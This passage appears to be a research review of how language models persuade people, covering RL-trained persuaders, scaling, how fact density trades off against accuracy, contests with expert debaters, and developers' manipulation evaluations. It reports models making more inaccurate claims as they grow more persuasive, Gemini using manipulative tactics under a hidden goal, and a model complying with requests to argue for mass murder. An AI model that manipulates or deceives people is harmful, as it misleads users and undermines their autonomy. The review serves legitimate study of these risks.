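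The researchers excluded more than half of the games in the experiments with people. In the second experiment, they started with 413 games and dropped 47 that the players had not finished and 182 in which the persuadee's first choice didn't fit their assigned values, which left 184. In the third, they started with 422, dropped 52 and 224 for the corresponding reasons, and kept 146.

This left o3 with very few games in the third experiment. It won 10 of 23 (43%) in the hidden condition and 17 of 18 (94%) in the revealed condition. If every game were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 26% to 63% and 74% to 99%. The true uncertainty is larger because one person could play up to five games.

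The researchers also dropped a larger share of o3's finished games (72% in the hidden condition and 78% in the revealed condition) than of human persuaders' games (45% and 52%). Persuadees made their first choice before they saw any message, so o3 can't have caused the difference. But the games that remained may have involved different kinds of people.

When the researchers put the excluded games back into the third experiment, the gap between o3's hidden and revealed conditions was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13), and neither was the difference between that gap and the smaller one for human persuaders (p = 0.26). But o3's lead over humans in the hidden condition became significant (p = 0.007). The finding that o3 persuades people at least as well as humans do is therefore fairly solid. It is much less certain that o3 does better when it knows what the other person values.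 Forty-one games are too few to establish a jump from 43% to 94%. An effect that large would make such knowledge far more useful than the stored profiles in large personalisation experiments, which added less than half a point of attitude change.

### Newer models

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no MindGames results for later models seem to have appeared. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without using words to persuade anyone. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could let her watch the clock go in, send her out of the room and then take the clock out.

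For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arose, and asked the model questions about who believed what. This allows a direct comparison between understanding false beliefs and producing them. The percentages below cover the 440 tasks with false beliefs:

| Model | Answered the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
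| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the four models succeeded at explaining false beliefs far more often than at bringing them about, which supports the distinction between predicting and planning. The fourth, GPT-5, did about equally well at both and was the only model to outperform the study's 40 human participants, who had all passed a short screening test.

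GPT-5's result suggests that newer models have become better at making plans that account for what others think, but the task didn't test o3's main weakness. The characters went wherever the model sent them, and the model could work out from events what each had seen, without having to ask anyone anything. The task is therefore closer to the revealed condition of MindGames than to the hidden one.

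### Training a persuader to anticipate objections

If models don't consider the persuadee's mind on their own, developers can build that step into the system. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, did this with two small models of 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their system doesn't question the persuadee. It estimates what the persuadee thinks from the conversation so far, using two modules:

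- *The counterclaim predictor* prompts the persuader to list reasons for the opposite view. Three of these go into its instructions as objections the persuadee may hold.
- *The attitude predictor* estimates how far the persuadee agrees with each objection. One network converts the conversation and the objection into lists of numbers, and a second, much smaller one uses them to pick one of five levels of agreement.

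In an example about the US vice presidency, the system estimated the persuadee's agreement at 7 out of 8 for the objection that the vice president takes over if the president dies, and 4 out of 8 for the objection that the vice president can break ties in the Senate. A persuader might do better to attack the second objection, which is probably easier to overcome.

The researchers trained the attitude predictor on about 25,000 examples of a persuadee's actual answers. It predicted exactly the right level 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step before answering, and 20% for random guessing. As with the trained scorer for choosing between drafts, training on the persuadee's responses helped more than a larger model's reasoning.

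Han and colleagues then trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different messages and learns from a numerical reward. The persuadee was another model, Qwen2.5-7B. After each exchange it rated its support for the claim and for the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4. Using both ratings corrects for models that agree with everything:

agreement = 0.5 + (support for the claim - support for the opposite) / 8.

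If agreement rose, the reward was the rise divided by the remaining gap to full agreement. If it fell, the penalty was the fall divided by the earlier level. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, while a smaller rise from 0.75 to 0.875 earns 0.125 / 0.25, or 0.5. The same rise therefore earns more when the persuadee already mostly agrees. Smaller penalties discouraged repetition and arguments of more than 200 tokens. The length penalty limits the effect of simulated persuadees' length bias.

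The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, after three turns each, across three sets of topics and three persuadee models:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.76 | 12.37 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 14.60 | 21.76 |
| ToMAP (both modules and reinforcement learning) | 17.48 | 24.35 |

GPT-4o scored 12.54 on the same test, about 5 points below even the weaker ToMAP model. Reinforcement learning alone improved the Qwen model by 2.8 points and the Llama model by 9.4, and the modules added another 2.9 and 2.6. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model more than 200 times the size of either persuader, scored 17.02. Gemma-3-27B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-R1 and not a reasoning model, scored 17.27.

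Han and colleagues also tested whether models could benefit without the training. They gave untrained models either the information from the two modules or a prompt to think longer and more carefully. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were:

| Persuader | Normal prompt | Prompt to think longer | With the modules' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.44 | 8.73 | 8.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.31 | 9.19 | 9.56 |
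| Gemma-3-27B | 11.92 | 12.58 | 13.26 |
| GPT-4o | 10.17 | 12.10 | 11.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.40 | 11.46 | 11.32 |

Thinking longer added 0.1 to 1.9 points, and the modules' information changed scores by -0.3 to 1.5 points. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B became slightly less persuasive with the information. The trained version scored 19.19 with it and 14.47 without it, so training had taught it to use the information.

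During training, ToMAP's private notes also grew longer while its arguments stayed about the same length. This fits the idea that planning an argument for a particular persuadee takes reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the longer notes caused the improvement.

The estimates of agreement mattered more than the list of objections. A version trained with only the counterclaim predictor averaged 11.9 points against Qwen2.5-7B, less than the 14.7 for reinforcement learning with neither module. The objections may distract the persuader if it has no estimate of which ones the persuadee holds. A version that received the persuadee's true attitudes scored 19.4, hardly better than ToMAP, which used imperfect estimates.

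The benefit was less consistent against other persuadees. These are the averages for the Qwen persuader:

| Persuadee | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

ToMAP gained most against Qwen2.5-7B, the model it had trained with. The modules made the persuader worse against Llama-3.1-8B, and against Phi-4 they did little more than undo the harm from reinforcement learning. The Llama persuader gained against all three models, but again most against Qwen2.5-7B. Much of what ToMAP learned may therefore be specific to how Qwen2.5-7B responds, and people are likely to differ from that model more than Phi-4 does.

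All of ToMAP's persuadees were models, so Han and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human judgment. Human experts read 100 conversations, 20 for each level of agreement, and inferred the persuadee's attitude from what it had written. Their inferences matched the persuadee's own rating 78% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.725, which is strong agreement.

This shows that the persuadee's ratings were consistent with its words, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person. A simulated persuadee's ratings and words can both change in response to text that would persuade no human. The trivial persuader that Moore and colleagues tested moved one simulated persuadee by 89 points out of 100 on internet censorship, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 1 point when arguing the same side. ToMAP's penalty for repetition discourages that shortcut, but the persuader could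 have learned others that work only on models.

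## Facts, length and model size as rival explanations

In tests with human readers, the largest well-measured gain from deliberation is 2.3 points, which came from having a trained scorer choose between the Llama models' replies. Models differ from one another by far more than that, and some of the most persuasive start answering in under a second. Most of their persuasiveness must therefore come from something other than deliberation, which may be their size, the training that shapes how they write, or the length of their messages and the number of facts in them.

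### Size and later training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first studied the effect of model size on persuasion using single messages, in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They found that each increase in size improved persuasiveness less than the one before. The study covered 24 models, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the most advanced were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

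The 2025 conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models without any special training for persuasion. The researchers measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. For the open models, their figures follow a standard approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

On this measure Llama-3-8B is "larger" than Qwen1.5-14B, because it has fewer parameters but learned from almost four times as much text.

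Across all 17 models, ten times the compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Each extra point therefore takes about 4.3 times the compute (10^(1/1.59)). If the trend continues, a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest models of early 2025 would score 3.2 points above their average of 10.6.

The effect of size is harder to judge among commercial models. After the initial training, developers train their models further in different and unpublished ways, so a larger model usually differs from a smaller one in this later training as well. If one company's very large model, trained to give short, balanced answers, persuades fewer people than another company's smaller model, trained to give long, detailed ones, size could still matter. The sizes are also outsiders' estimates, and errors in them would hide part of any real relationship.

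The results fit this concern. Among the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, ten times the compute added 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that their developers had trained further, it added only 0.32 points (-1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although both are probably much larger.

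Comparing two versions of GPT-4o comes closest to separating size from later training, because both are thought to be the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The gap was 3.14 points without selection between replies and 3.85 with it, so 3.50 is probably the average. On the fitted line, the same improvement would take about 160 times as much training compute. GPT-4o answers without private reasoning, so OpenAI made it much more persuasive without adding deliberation.

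Newer models don't rank by general ability either. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with 12,988 people and four models. The models argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition or that the US minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. The table shows how far each model raised the share of people on its side, in percentage points:

| Model | Tuition | Minimum wage |
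|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

These figures count people who switched to the model's side, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0-100 scale. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, was about double o3's. GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning first, yet it persuaded about as many people as Grok 4. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning, but neither reasoning nor a high exam score gave Grok 4 a visible lead.

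Chen and colleagues conclude instead that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. All four models beat a human campaign video, which raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 points. An earlier study by the same group had found no clear difference between a chatbot and a video. But the two studies used different models and different samples, and neither of the group's two new experiments directly compared an older and a newer model from the same company. Improvements in later training could explain the improvement in persuasiveness just as well as greater general ability.

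### Telling the model how to persuade

A model's instructions also matter. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. Six of them described a single approach:

- *Information:* present plenty of facts and evidence.
- *Storytelling:* share experiences and build a narrative.
- *Norms:* show that other people, especially similar people, agree.
- *Moral reframing:* connect the policy to the audience's values.
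- *Deep canvassing:* draw out the person's views before arguing.
- *Debate:* use the rhetorical techniques of British parliamentary debates.

A seventh prompt, called "mega", described all of these and let the model use any or none of them. The last prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The information prompt worked best, with an effect 2.29 points (27%) larger than the basic prompt's. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. These approaches may still work when people use them. For example, listeners might not believe in a chatbot's empathy, or the models might have carried out the instructions badly.

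The mega prompt is the most relevant to deliberation because it instructed the model to work out a strategy for each conversation. A model that was good at this should have done at least as well as one that always used facts, since it could have chosen facts every time, but the model given the mega prompt did worse. The models in these experiments evidently lacked, or didn't act on, the information that facts tend to persuade better than stories. A reasoning model might choose better, but it would first have to learn this, and it won't necessarily do so by thinking longer.

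Chen and colleagues then gave the same information prompt to newer models and found no overall advantage. The effects below combine both issues, again in percentage points of people on the model's side:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so the three small gains could easily be due to chance, but the loss for GPT-4.1 is less likely to be. A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, again found that the prompt made OpenAI's model, by then GPT-5, substantially less persuasive.

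This result is stronger evidence against the claim that the information prompt always works than against the idea that facts persuade. Newer models may supply plenty of facts without being told to, which would leave the prompt little to add. For the GPT models, the prompt may have produced a dry list that people stopped reading, or it may have failed to increase the number of facts. Counting the claims in each conversation would help distinguish these explanations. The experiments also covered only two issues, both familiar to most Americans, compared with 707 in the British study.

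### Counting the facts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether facts explained the differences between prompts by measuring information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. This would include "Traffic deaths fell by a third after the ban" but not "our children deserve better." GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

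Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each additional claim went with a rise of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but it is very uncertain (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. The researchers estimated that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation, and 75% among commercial models.

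The combinations that the study's statistical model picked as most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The language models made 22.5 claims per conversation in these combinations and 5.6 overall. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would add about 5 points, most of the 6.5-point difference.

The number of claims might also explain why conversations persuade people more than single messages do. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage in their smaller study. A conversation lets a model answer the person's own objections, which would be a form of audience modelling. But it also gives the model several more messages in which to present facts, and keeps the person on the subject for nine minutes on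 average. A fair test of whether answering objections matters would compare a conversation with a single message that contained as many claims.

### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the claims were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' own. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate:

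| Change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62%, against 78% with other prompts |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56%, against 70% |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72%, against 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | 12.5 points lower |
| Choosing between replies with a trained scorer, Llama models | 2.2 points lower |

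In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

People can hear more accurate claims even when a smaller share of the claims is accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which about 15 or more were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which fewer than 8 were accurate. The information prompt therefore exposed people to about twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

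*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests one explanation, which is that models run out of claims they can make reliably and then turn to weaker ones. On this view, the false claims are a by-product of making many claims and do not themselves make the model more persuasive.

The evidence mostly supports this. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points and had little effect on persuasiveness.

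People don't seem to notice the difference in accuracy. In the later experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the persuadee's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### AI against expert persuaders

The comparison with human experts tested the facts explanation more strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues gave every AI persuader the information prompt and compared them with several groups of human persuaders, who could win prize money. The people being persuaded weren't told whether their partner was human.

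AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite debaters and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI.

The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among people who already leaned towards the persuader's side. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), as one would expect if AI won by telling people things they didn't know.

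The most visible difference was that the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied far faster. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers slowed the AI to roughly the debaters' speed, an average of 92 seconds per reply, and cut its messages to a target of 51 words. They then compared it with debaters who had returned for coaching. The debaters' figures for words and claims below follow from the increases the researchers reported.

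| Persuader | Words per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 37 | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 51 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Debaters after coaching | 61 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 52 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

When the AI was restricted to human length and speed, its lead over very good debaters with coaching disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (-1.7 to 1.6). The AI's large advantage therefore depended on being able to write long messages quickly.

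The 92 seconds came from a delay that the software drew at random from a range based on the debaters' reply times. The restricted AI didn't use the wait to reason, revise or compare drafts, so its loss doesn't show that thinking before a reply is useless.

The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A long wait might make people lose interest, or it might make the partner seem more thoughtful. Testing long and short replies, each with a short and a long delay, would separate the two effects. This matters for private reasoning because it takes time. If a one-minute wait by itself reduces persuasion by 2 points, a thinking mode would have to improve the message by more than 2 points to be more persuasive overall in a live chat. The delay wouldn't matter in an email, where the reader wouldn't notice it.

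Persuadees' ratings suggest that length mattered more than delay. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Long delays alone should have hurt enjoyment at least as much as learning.

### Facts or just words

Shorter messages contain fewer facts, so the restriction could have made the AI less persuasive by removing facts or by removing words. Words per reply fell by 83% and claims per conversation by about 68%. If the conversations had similar numbers of replies, the restricted AI made nearly twice as many claims per word as the unrestricted AI, yet persuaded less. Persuasion evidently depends on the total a person hears rather than on the number of claims per word. But total claims and total words rise and fall together, so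 this result fits either explanation.

Two findings count against length alone as the explanation. The information prompt was more persuasive than other prompts that also set no length limit, which suggests that content matters. In the 2025 experiments, people's sense of having learned something also correlated with persuasion, as did the number of claims. Neither finding is conclusive, because an instruction to use facts probably makes messages longer too.

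Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the debater experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness. The fit is close, but it comes from a handful of group averages, so it is weak evidence about individual conversations. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, and anything else that sets AI apart from humans, such as grammar, speed or word count, would also correlate with persuasion across these groups.

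The table of restricted and unrestricted AI contains a further difficulty. Suppose that

effect = a + b × ln(claims).

Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect by 4.2 points, so b is 4.2 / ln(37/12), or about 3.7. The coached debaters, who made 4.6 claims, were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12, although with this value of b the additional claims should have added 3.6 points. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive than each of the AI's, or else the debaters persuaded people partly by other means. In the researchers' regression that includes the restricted AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this could be chance (p = 0.07).

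In the MindGames experiments, too, persuaders who revealed more information didn't reliably win more games. They had only a few facts to use, and some of those hurt their case, so choosing which facts to reveal mattered more than it does in an ordinary political argument.

The best test would randomly vary the number of facts in a message. Two messages supporting the car ban could have the same length, tone and structure, but one would contain twelve checkable claims and the other four, with general remarks filling the remaining space. So far the experiments have randomised instructions and limits, each of which changes several features of a message at once.

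### The case for conviction

A rival explanation is that models persuade because they sound certain. It comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a quiz experiment with 1,242 participants. Some answered ten two-choice questions while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer in a chat. Both sides earned money for success.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote 14.

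The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate feature. If Claude uses more of a certain kind of word, and persuaders who use more of those words succeed more often, then

effect through the feature = (Claude's extra use) × (gain in success per unit of use).

The researchers tested word count, emotional tone and three kinds of wording: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximisers such as "completely" and "totally". With all five in the same statistical model, only maximisers had a statistically significant effect. They therefore suggest that making extremely confident claims may have helped Claude persuade people.

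However, the estimate for word count was larger. Word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points of Claude's lead of about 8, and maximisers for 1.4. The word-count estimate was so uncertain that its interval included zero. This is unsurprising, because Claude wrote so much more than the humans that the data can hardly separate the effect of writing more from the effect of being Claude. The quiz is therefore evidence that confident wording may help a little, but not that it matters more than length.

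A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, only partly supports conviction as an explanation. DeepSeek used maximisers even more often than Claude, and they again seemed to help. But its overall success rate of 62.6% was not significantly higher than the 59.3% of human persuaders on comparable questions. The researchers also counted words regardless of context, so "you're completely right" would score the same as "this is completely false".

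In the debater experiments, by contrast, AI won despite using fewer words of strong conviction than humans. The task may explain the difference. People who don't know the answer to a trivia question can judge little besides how sure the other party sounds, and a 70-word chat is too short to include 37 facts. A long argument about policy gives people more to weigh than the speaker's confidence.

Sounding certain also seems to work less well on people who have caught the persuader being wrong. Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about 1 point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time until they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer despite its arguments against it, and 60.5% of the time after that.

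### Whether deliberation could work through facts

If facts explain much of a model's persuasiveness, deliberation might still help by supplying them. A model that plans its argument could recall more evidence, or choose the evidence that bears most on the person's doubts. As a rough approximation, let n be the number of claims and v the average effect of each. Then

gain from deliberation = v × (extra claims) + n × (rise in v).

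With ten claims worth 0.30 points each, two more would add 0.6 points. Keeping to ten claims but choosing better ones, worth an average of 0.36 points each, would add the same amount.

The first route can add little more in a conversation, because a current model can already make 37 claims without deliberating, and each further claim adds less than the one before. On the logarithmic curve above, going from 37 claims to 47 would add about 0.9 points, if people were willing to read that much. Extra facts should add more in a short message, or on an obscure subject where the model produces few facts without deliberating.

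Better choice of facts looks like a more promising explanation, and selection between replies provides some evidence for it. In the 2025 experiments, the trained scorer raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. For the commercial models in the third experiment, they explain about 0.1 points of a 0.8-point gain. The scorer must have selected for something else that people responded to, perhaps more relevant facts or a clearer or friendlier way of putting them. The figure of 0.30 comes from comparing prompts and may be too low for the Llama models, but it would have to be several times higher to account for the whole gain.

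The coached debaters suggest the same thing, since they matched the restricted AI while making fewer than half as many claims. Their choice of facts may be one reason, since they had researched the issues for hours, but they had also had many of these conversations before, and that practice may have helped.

Deliberation could also make a model less persuasive if the model dropped false claims without replacing them with true ones. If GPT-4o removed all the inaccurate claims from a typical information-heavy conversation, it would lose nine or ten of its 25 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, that would reduce its persuasive effect by nearly 3 points.

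An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving one model's facts to another. Each group of readers would get messages of the same length from one of four versions:

1. The model with its thinking mode off, using whatever facts it likes.
2. The same model with thinking on.
3. The model with thinking off, but with a list of the facts that the second version used.
4. The model with thinking off and a list of the same number of facts, picked at random from relevant and accurate ones.

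If the second and third versions do equally well and both beat the first, reasoning helps by finding facts. If the fourth does as well as those two, the number of facts explains the gain and the choice of facts doesn't matter. If the second version beats the third, reasoning also improves how the model uses its facts, for example by ordering them better.

Such an experiment would need about 25,000 people to detect a difference of 1 point, or about 6,300 for each of the four versions. This estimate uses the formula given earlier for personalisation, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each of the two largest experiments of 2025 had more than 25,000 participants.

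## Testing how persuasive a model can be

Some AI developers test new models for persuasion and other potentially dangerous abilities before release. Such a test should estimate what a determined user could get from the model, which may be more than it achieves with a plain prompt. Testers call trying to bring out the most a model can do "elicitation". For persuasion, this could mean turning on thinking mode, having the model write several drafts and choosing one, or giving it facts about the reader.

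Testing a model without draft selection or personalisation underestimates how persuasive it can be, and the size of the error depends on the model. Going by the average gains in the 2025 experiments by AISI and its university partners, such a test would have missed about 1 point out of roughly 10 for a commercial model. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a test with only one draft would have missed a third of the persuasive effect that a user with a trained scorer could achieve. The effect of thinking mode on human readers is still unknown.

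A test can also overstate a model's ability to persuade if it uses language models instead of people as the audience. Zhao and colleagues found that even meaningless padding made an argument more persuasive to a language model, so a system could score well just by writing more.

### What developers and governments do

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The other tracked risks were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, has three tracked categories, none of which is persuasion.

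OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The day after the update, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would monitor the use of its released models for violations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Limits on campaigning can reduce harm no matter how persuasive a model is. But monitoring begins only after release, and a user can copy a message out of ChatGPT and send it elsewhere. Without a test, OpenAI also has less basis for judging how much monitoring it needs.

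Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025. This is a threshold at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Google describes the threshold as exploratory and doesn't express it as a number of points, so no result on a 0-100 scale would automatically show that a model has reached it.

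Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

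Google aims to use suitable software and inference compute in its safety tests, and acknowledges that outsiders may put more effort into elicitation than its testers. In its cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. The software also prompted the model to think about its plans and adjust them. Google doesn't mention a thinking setting, a choice between drafts or personal data in its description of the manipulation test. Gemini 3 Pro can reason before it answers, so the test may well have included some reasoning, but it is unclear how much.

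A practical reason for this difference is that a computer can check immediately whether a hacking attempt worked, so failed attempts waste little time. But each attempt at persuasion needs a person, and researchers can't reset that person's opinion and try again.

Anthropic tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary, the model uses the tools of a simulated social media platform, where it has to deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

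Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appears saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish stronger models. Both are good reasons for caution. A harder simulation would fix only the saturation, so a better test would also need human participants.

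xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, also includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. The second mode probably uses more computation per answer, so a result from one mode may not hold for the other.

Among public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has done the most extensive work with human participants, including the 2025 experiments and the later comparison of AI with expert persuaders. In the comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues name the six AI models in the main text but not their reasoning settings. They published 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts under the institute's policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use them, together with persuasion outcomes, to train a more persuasive model. Withholding them makes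 the results harder to check, but the training risk is realistic, since the scorer that improved the Llama models learned from this kind of data.

### Attempts and success

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) measures only how often a model tries to persuade when someone asks it to, so its results don't show how persuasive the model is. In results from August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. On clearly harmful subjects, even the most cautious of the four tried in about a quarter of cases.

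*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a February 2026 update from the research group FAR.AI, found that newer models had diverged in their willingness to persuade on such topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful subjects. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to argue for mass murder.

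Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below its manipulation threshold is compatible with this, because Google judged that mainly by the model's success with human participants. Likewise, GPT-5.1's refusals don't show that it would be unpersuasive if someone got around them.

Researchers can also measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics once it has agreed to persuade. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, did this with Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence people's views on public policy, their choice between two investment funds, or their choice between two food supplements. Each participant had one of three experiences:

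- *Explicit steering.* The model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- *Non-explicit steering.* The model had the same kind of hidden goal, but with instructions not to deceive the person or make up information.
- *Flip cards.* The person read one-sided information without talking to a model.

The researchers had another language model check the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, signed a petition or donated. With both versions, people changed their opinions and signed a petition more often than with the flip cards.

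In the other two areas, explicit steering sometimes helped. It led more people to strengthen their existing investment preferences and more people to switch supplements. With non-explicit steering, the model was worse than the flip cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging, and that the flip cards, which looked like reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing.

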